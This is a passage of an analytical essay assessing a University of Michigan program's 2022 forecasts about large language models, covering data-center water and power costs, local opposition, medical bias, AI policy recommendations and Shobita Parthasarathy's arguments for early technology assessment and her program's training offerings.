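Okerlund and colleagues wrote that a medium-sized data center needs 360,000 gallons of water a day, and compared this with the 5 billion gallons that Ann Arbor, a city of nearly 130,000 people, uses in a year. They did not convert the figures to the same period:

360,000 × 365 ≈ 131 million gallons a year

131 million ÷ 5 billion ≈ 2.6%

One such data center therefore uses as much water as about 3,400 Ann Arbor residents, based on a per-person average that includes water used by the city's businesses. This is significant for a small town but much less than a quick reading suggests. The University of Michigan's *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* (2022) added to the confusion by giving 360,000 gallons a day as the amount LLMs in general require.

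Later figures show why a data center's location matters. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, roughly three and a half times Ann Arbor's use. But in The Dalles, Oregon, Google used more than a quarter of the local supply in 2021. The team had noted that Google was keeping its water use there secret, and the city disclosed the figure in December 2022.

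The team also expected people near data centers to pay more for electricity. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industry at the utilities they studied. A household that uses 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, about the US average, would pay roughly $18 more a year. An MIT working paper put the increase in residential rates at 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At July 2026 prices, that is about $40 a year for the same household.

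So the forecast was right about the direction, though the average effect on households has been small. It also seems to have been right about who would suffer most. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a study in which lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs. The effect may grow, since data centers used about 2% of US electricity when the team was writing and EconoTimes cites a projection of 11.8% by 2030.

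### Local opposition

Okerlund and colleagues expected residents' objections to have little effect on where companies built data centers. Their prediction fits what happened in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus data center near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had heavy industrial pollution. In July 2025 county officials approved 15 of the turbines despite residents' protests.

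The November 2026 elections point the other way. Voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers, and only one town voted in the industry's favor, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. In Texas, the newly elected senator James Talarico had called for ending a data center sales tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion, Ruddock notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

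The team underestimated how broad the opposition would become. Their analogies were mostly about marginalized communities that faced a powerful company alone, but higher bills also anger people with more political influence. Black environmental organizers had fought data centers for years before the elections, as Mahoney reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), but the votes do not show that poor or Black communities can now stop a project by themselves.

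The British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, a step the team had expected the US government to take. This status does not in itself make protest a crime, and American opponents still have legal ways to block construction.

### Privacy, bias, work and suspicion

People have not become as guarded as the team expected. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning. Many users therefore tell it things they might hide from a doctor. Website owners have been more cautious. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that, within a year, owners had barred AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used corpus.

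OpenAI's response to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide resembles the Boeing analogy. In November 2025 the company argued in court that the teenager had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. But it had already added parental controls, so it was changing the product while blaming the user.

Tests have found medical bias in LLMs of the kind suggested by the spirometer example. Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four LLMs questions about race and medicine, including lung capacity, and all of them sometimes repeated debunked racial claims. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black and homeless, and advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. Some of this bias would lead to unnecessary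 treatment, whereas the bias in spirometers leads doctors to miss disease.

The forecasts about work hold up fairly well. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI, and in 2025 TikTok's moderators in Berlin struck over a plan to replace them with AI and contractors. The team also expected low-paid workers in poorer countries to deal with the technology's worst failures. Time reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labeling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. They had finished before TAP's report came out, but the public did not yet know about their work.

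The arms race over detection began almost immediately. OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because it was too inaccurate. By August 2025 Turnitin was selling software to detect when students had disguised AI writing with other tools. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Suspicion has therefore fallen partly on the groups the team worried about, although this did not follow from the plagiarism analogy.

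### Whether models only replicate the past

Okerlund and colleagues told developers that LLMs are conservative and "replicate the past", and that nobody should treat them as a source of intelligence. In 2023, Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, disputed this kind of view, arguing that human performance is not an upper limit for LLMs and that they need not express the values found in web text.

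A mathematical proof has settled part of this dispute in Bowman's favor. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that came out of work with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI described the work in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). A computer has checked every step of the proof, which was not in any corpus. The team described fine-tuning only as a light correction with hand-picked examples, but developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, which lets a model learn methods that no human has written down.

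Their warning still applies to some extent where answers are harder to check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The medical studies also show that old prejudices persist in capable models. It was reasonable to say that LLMs inherit assumptions from their training data, but wrong to conclude that they could do nothing new.

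The report's biggest omission is autonomous agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by running programs and using other tools. The report describes a person entering text and a model returning more text. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The team chose data-processing technologies as its functional analogies, so it had little reason to consider what happens when software acts by itself. Automated stock trading, which contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, would have been a useful case.

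The team was partly right that a handful of companies would control LLMs. Control over how people use LLMs has spread much further than the ability to train the best ones. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three. Anthropic was not on the team's list of major developers. But many companies now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) names Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

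### The recommendations and what governments adopted

Okerlund and colleagues made 12 policy recommendations, mostly to the US government. Governments elsewhere have adopted more of them, especially in China and the European Union, whose AI Act became law in 2024.

| Recommendation | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Evaluate and approve LLMs before use, give regulators access to corpora, publish complaints and label all output | The US has no approval system. China requires security assessments for many public chatbots, and labels on AI-generated content. The EU requires technical documentation, a public summary of training data and machine-readable marks on output. |
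| 2. Regulate apps more strictly where errors matter more | The EU's AI Act takes this approach. |
| 3. Publish yearly evaluations of LLMs by a standards body | NIST has evaluated some models, including DeepSeek's in 2025, but publishes no yearly survey of the kind proposed. |
| 4. Pass a comprehensive US privacy law | Congress has not done so. About 20 states have their own laws. |
| 5. Stop government LLM apps from collecting personal information | The US has no general ban. |
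| 6. Employ full-time advisers on technology's social effects in agencies | Federal agencies appointed chief AI officers in 2024, with a broader role that now includes promoting AI. |
| 7. Clarify copyright and patent rules for AI-generated work | The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts does not by itself make someone an author. |
| 8. Assess data centers' effects on power prices, local communities, mining and the climate | A presidential order of July 2025 aimed to speed up environmental reviews instead. |
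| 9. Set global labor standards for technology work, including mining | The International Labour Organization began negotiating standards for platform work in 2025. These would cover some data workers but not miners. |
| 10. Evaluate the psychological risks of AI for workers | US workplace-safety regulators have not taken on this role. |
| 11. Provide retraining, a basic income and universal health care | Congress has not created a basic income or universal health care. |
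| 12. Increase National Science Foundation funding for LLMs | The foundation committed $75 million in 2025 to open models for science. |

TAP can claim little credit for the European law, because the European Commission had already proposed it in 2021 and the team discussed the proposal in its report. China's system comes closest to the approval process the team wanted, but it also requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Okerlund and colleagues do not discuss the risk that a government with the power to block inaccurate or biased LLMs could also block them for political reasons.

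Under their code of conduct, developers should build corpora carefully for the purpose, open them to public scrutiny and let authors opt out. They should also maintain existing models before making new ones, and help marginalized communities develop their own. EU law now requires developers to respect copyright holders' opt-outs. Most companies still keep their corpora secret, including many that release open-weight models, although the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. The code also advises against making a few general-purpose LLMs and adapting them to everything, but the industry has since developed that way.

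## Parthasarathy's arguments on AI policy and the program's training

Before she wrote about AI, Parthasarathy published two books comparing how different countries handled the same biotechnology. In *Building Genetic Medicine* (2007), she followed testing for inherited breast cancer risk in the United States and Britain. Both countries' tests looked for mutations in the same genes, but their health systems differed on who needed testing. Myriad Genetics sold its test through American doctors to almost anyone who could pay. Britain's National Health Service first sorted people by family history, then offered testing and counseling to those at high risk.

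*Patent Politics* (2017) compares American and European patent law. When Harvard sought patents on a mouse engineered to develop cancer, each patent office's rules determined which objections its officials had to consider. The US office granted a patent in 1988, treating the matter as a technical question about whether the mouse was a new and useful invention. European law bars patents on inventions that offend morality, so examiners there also weighed the animal's suffering against the medical benefit. After years of opposition, the European Patent Office narrowed the patent.

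Ramesh reports that the first book influenced the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision on gene patents. That influence is hard to trace in the ruling, which depended on whether DNA taken from the body is a product of nature.

### Proposals for AI

Parthasarathy discussed TAP's LLM report with Nature in April 2022, in an interview that Scientific American reprinted as *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science*. She had originally expected LLMs to empower people, for instance by summarizing technical topics, but had come to worry that the summaries would drop nuance and uncertainty without readers noticing. Besides the transparency that the report recommended, she wanted the National Science Foundation to support a model trained on all publicly available scientific articles. A 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee supported her worry about summaries, finding that LLM summaries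 of research were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalize too broadly.

She later joined two expert retreats on AI in science, which Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025) describe in *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*. In a signed statement, she and 23 co-authors asked scientists to disclose their use of AI and verify what it produces.

Her fullest proposals come from a paper for those retreats, written with Jared Katzman, a doctoral student at Michigan. A short version appeared as Parthasarathy and Katzman's *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All* (2024) and a longer one as *Bringing Power In*, a chapter in the 2025 book. They propose that:

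- Governments assess AI products before they reach the market, prohibit those that disproportionately harm marginalized communities, and examine who will use a product and where, as well as its data and algorithms.
- Funders and developers ask communities what they need before deciding what to build, pay them for their advice, and accept a refusal.
- Technology companies set up equity teams that report to the chief executive and have long-term funding and whistleblower protection.
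- Universities teach the social effects of technology inside core engineering courses, with humanists and social scientists as the teachers.

Parthasarathy and Katzman think most existing remedies are too narrow. Several American cities banned facial recognition because it performed badly on some groups, which leaves open whether they would allow an accurate system in a neighborhood that police already watch heavily. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, but Parthasarathy and Katzman warned that the law was vague and that auditors would face pressure to be lenient. Compliance was an even bigger problem, as Lucas Wright and colleagues found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked in 2024.

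Since 2025 Parthasarathy has also written a column for *Science*. In January 2026 she argued that the decline in public trust is more a problem of innovation and expertise than of communication. She suggested that scientists press the companies that license their inventions to hold prices down and keep repairing devices after they become obsolete, according to the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science*. She also co-hosts *The Received Wisdom*, a podcast on science and society. Her two appearances before Congress in 2021 concerned energy innovation, not AI, according to CCMNT Speakers' *Shobita Parthasarathy*.

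### The argument in outline

Her case for early assessment rests on three premises:

1. People can foresee many of a technology's social effects.
2. A technology's design reflects the priorities of those who build it and pay for it.
3. The people a technology affects know things about it that its developers do not.

She concludes that governments should assess technologies early, and that engineers should share the work with social scientists and affected communities.

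### Foresight

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to know, but expensive to change once they are clear, because companies and users have come to depend on it. Jamieson and colleagues cite a similar warning from the US National Academies that early concerns about a technology differ from those that surface once it is widely used. Language models add a further difficulty because, Bowman argued in 2023, many of their important abilities emerge unpredictably as developers invest more in them.

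TAP argues that societies respond to new technologies in recurring ways. This argument is more convincing for some effects than for others. In a 2023 comment on medical AI that the Ford School reproduced, Parthasarathy said that "health care systems don't even know what data they're missing". An assessor can expect incomplete patient records to cause problems without knowing what next year's model can do. But an assessor who does not foresee a new ability will also miss the social questions it raises, so a single review before launch cannot be enough. Urs Gasser, a governance scholar at the Technical University of Munich who attended the same retreats, wants rules that allow for learning. TAP's proposal to evaluate LLMs yearly would allow some of that learning.

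### Design and money

Parthasarathy and Katzman point out that companies fund far more AI research than governments or foundations do. They also cite a study of computer scientists at just four universities, which found that 58% of researchers on ethical technology get money from industry. They argue that a company's priorities can distort even an attempt at fairness, and give the example of a Google contractor trying to make facial recognition work better on dark skin. The contractor paid homeless Black men in Atlanta a few dollars to play with a phone, which photographed them without their informed consent.

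STS scholars have disagreed about how much a design reveals about its makers. A famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep out buses carrying poor and Black New Yorkers. In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that the parkways already banned buses and that other roads led to the beaches. Users can also change what a technology is for, as the farmers in TAP's history of the car did.

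Outside criticism can change a design too. After Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published their 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis software, the companies they had named cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. So money influences design but doesn't fully determine it. Parthasarathy's proposals depend on this, because assessments and community pressure would be pointless if they could not change what companies build.

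### Community knowledge and disputed values

Parthasarathy and Katzman's best example of communities' knowledge comes from Pittsburgh. Residents living near a polluting factory could not get officials' attention because they lacked data. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University worked with them on a system that combined residents' reports of smells with video of the smokestacks and readings of air quality and wind. Federal environmental regulators then agreed to check whether the factory was obeying the rules, and less than a year later its owner, DTE Energy, announced that it would close. The residents clearly knew where and when to look, but it is less certain that their data led to the closure, since DTE blamed a weak steel market.

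Sympathetic readers have asked who counts as the community. A University of Virginia professor, replying in Issues in Science and Technology's *Considering "Community"* (2024), called the term vague and wrote that anyone using it must specify who is convening the group and how. The professor gave the example of students, who have little say over the AI systems that universities enroll them in, and proposed a student council with a role in buying decisions.

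Harry Collins and Robert Evans raised a related problem in 2002. They argued that STS scholars had shown why people without credentials should contribute to technical decisions but not where that participation should stop. They wanted to distinguish people with relevant experience from the public at large. Residents who have breathed factory smoke for years would have such experience, but people do not learn how a credit-scoring model works just by being poor or Black. Parthasarathy and Katzman accept that most people do not know the technical details, but they argue that marginalized people understand the imbalances of power behind AI bias better than anyone else.

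They do not say how a regulator should decide when members of a community disagree, or when a government rejects equity as a goal. The second problem already exists in the United States, where President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only LLMs that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI. An American approval system would therefore carry the same political risk as China's.

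### The cost of early assessment

Business leaders and some governments object to regulating AI before harm has occurred. Paddy Srinivasan, who runs the cloud company DigitalOcean, said in July 2025 that companies needed another three to five years to innovate first, as Jones (2025) reported in *As EU cracks down on AI*. Argentina's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, has argued that AI may reduce the need for rules by giving people information they used to lack, according to Digital Watch's *Regulating at the Speed of Code*. That information could help a customer choose a product, but it would do little for someone police arrest because of a false facial recognition match, since that person never chose the software.

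A stronger objection is that delay also harms people. Parthasarathy and Katzman name better cancer screening as one of AI's likely benefits. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, and those without it found 5.0. In a country that screens a million women a year, a one-year delay would mean about 1,400 cancers found later or not at all, although some might never have caused illness.

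Parthasarathy and Katzman model their proposal on US environmental law, which requires closer review of riskier projects. Fewer than 1% of projects need a full impact statement, but the statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The law also lets an agency approve a harmful project once it has studied the harm, so it is a weak precedent for the prohibitions they want. Their favorite example of a good AI assessment, New York's study of facial recognition in schools, came out 32 months after the governor signed the law ordering it. They mistakenly credit the state legislature with the ban that followed.

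A wait of that length is tolerable for school cameras, which were temporarily banned in the meantime and had no proven benefit, but it would be hard to justify for every new language model. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad legal definition of advanced AI would burden relatively benign models. The same criticism applies to Parthasarathy and Katzman's standard, because they do not say how large a difference between groups makes a harm "disproportionate". US employment regulators at least have a rule of thumb that a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's.

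Parthasarathy and Katzman concede that designing technology with communities may be slower and harder to scale, but they think it is more likely to produce social benefits. According to the Ford School, Parthasarathy argued in a May 2026 column in Science that marginalized communities face compounding risks while governments and companies resist regulation for the sake of innovation. Her argument is a fair reply to people who consider only the drawbacks of regulation, but it supports quick, limited reviews of high-risk uses better than requiring approval for everything.

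### Catastrophic risk

Parthasarathy has written little about the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause mass deaths or escape human control. Parthasarathy and Katzman mention it mainly as a concern that competes with existing harms for attention. They write that civic groups had warned for years about harms such as algorithmic bias, but that these warnings had little impact compared with worries about existential risk. They add that some people signed a well-known open letter on AI risk in March 2023 to draw attention to those existing harms.

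The evidence that one concern crowds out the other is weak, at least among the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain, and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make them less worried about immediate harms. But policymakers have limited time, so the two concerns may still compete for their attention.

More seriously, an equity assessment could miss a catastrophic risk, because auditors looking for discrimination would have no particular reason to test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers' safety tests do cover such abilities, but Parthasarathy and Katzman criticized a 2023 presidential order that required companies to disclose the results, saying it would probably focus regulators on technical matters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Parthasarathy and Katzman's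 demand for review before release still overlaps with that of Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who wrote in Science in 2024 that governments should be ready to license the most capable systems. A single review could cover both discrimination and catastrophic risks if its staff had expertise in both.

### The graduate certificate

STPP has been training people for this sort of work since 2006, when it created a graduate certificate. Master's and doctoral students from any field can apply without a background in science or policy, according to STPP's *Graduate certificate*. Students in dentistry, law and engineering have taken it. Applicants need at least a B average and one semester of grades.

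The certificate takes 12 credits. Half come from two required courses, one on analyzing science and technology policy and the other on the political environment of policymaking. Students choose the rest from an approved list of courses across the university. They learn to analyze policy and explain technical subjects to a broad audience, and they can get career advice and grants. STPP notes that most master's students can count only six of the credits toward their main degree, so they have to take six extra.

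That rule kept many of the Ford School's own students out. In February 2025 the program announced a concentration for master of public policy students. They take the policy analysis course and six more credits, and receive a designation on their diploma. The program also opened the certificate to the university's postdoctoral fellows from March 2025, after a growing number of inquiries from people who were not graduate students at the university (STPP's *STPP Expands Education Offerings* (2025)). Undergraduates can join a research corps or a student group on ethical AI.

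Molly Kleinman, STPP's managing director, earned the program's certificate in 2014, four years before she joined its staff.

### Fellowships and community partnerships

STPP's postdoctoral fellows have included Johanna Okerlund, the LLM report's lead author. Ben Green, another postdoctoral scholar at the Ford School, studied government algorithms and later became an assistant professor at the university's School of Information. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do so. His finding raises doubts about Parthasarathy and Katzman's proposal that regulators make sure users have the training to limit an AI system's bias.

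In November 2024 the Ford School announced plans for a fellowship that would bring early-career scientists and engineers into state policymaking in Michigan. STPP's Community Partnerships Initiative already researches questions that organizations in Detroit and southeast Michigan bring to it. STPP wrote a brief for the advocacy group We the People Michigan on ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire. Parthasarathy and Katzman call the technology unreliable and say it threatened to increase overpolicing in poor communities of color.

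The group used the brief to challenge the city's spending on ShotSpotter. Some residents wanted the system because of gun violence in their neighborhoods, and in October 2022 the city council voted five to four for a $7 million expansion.
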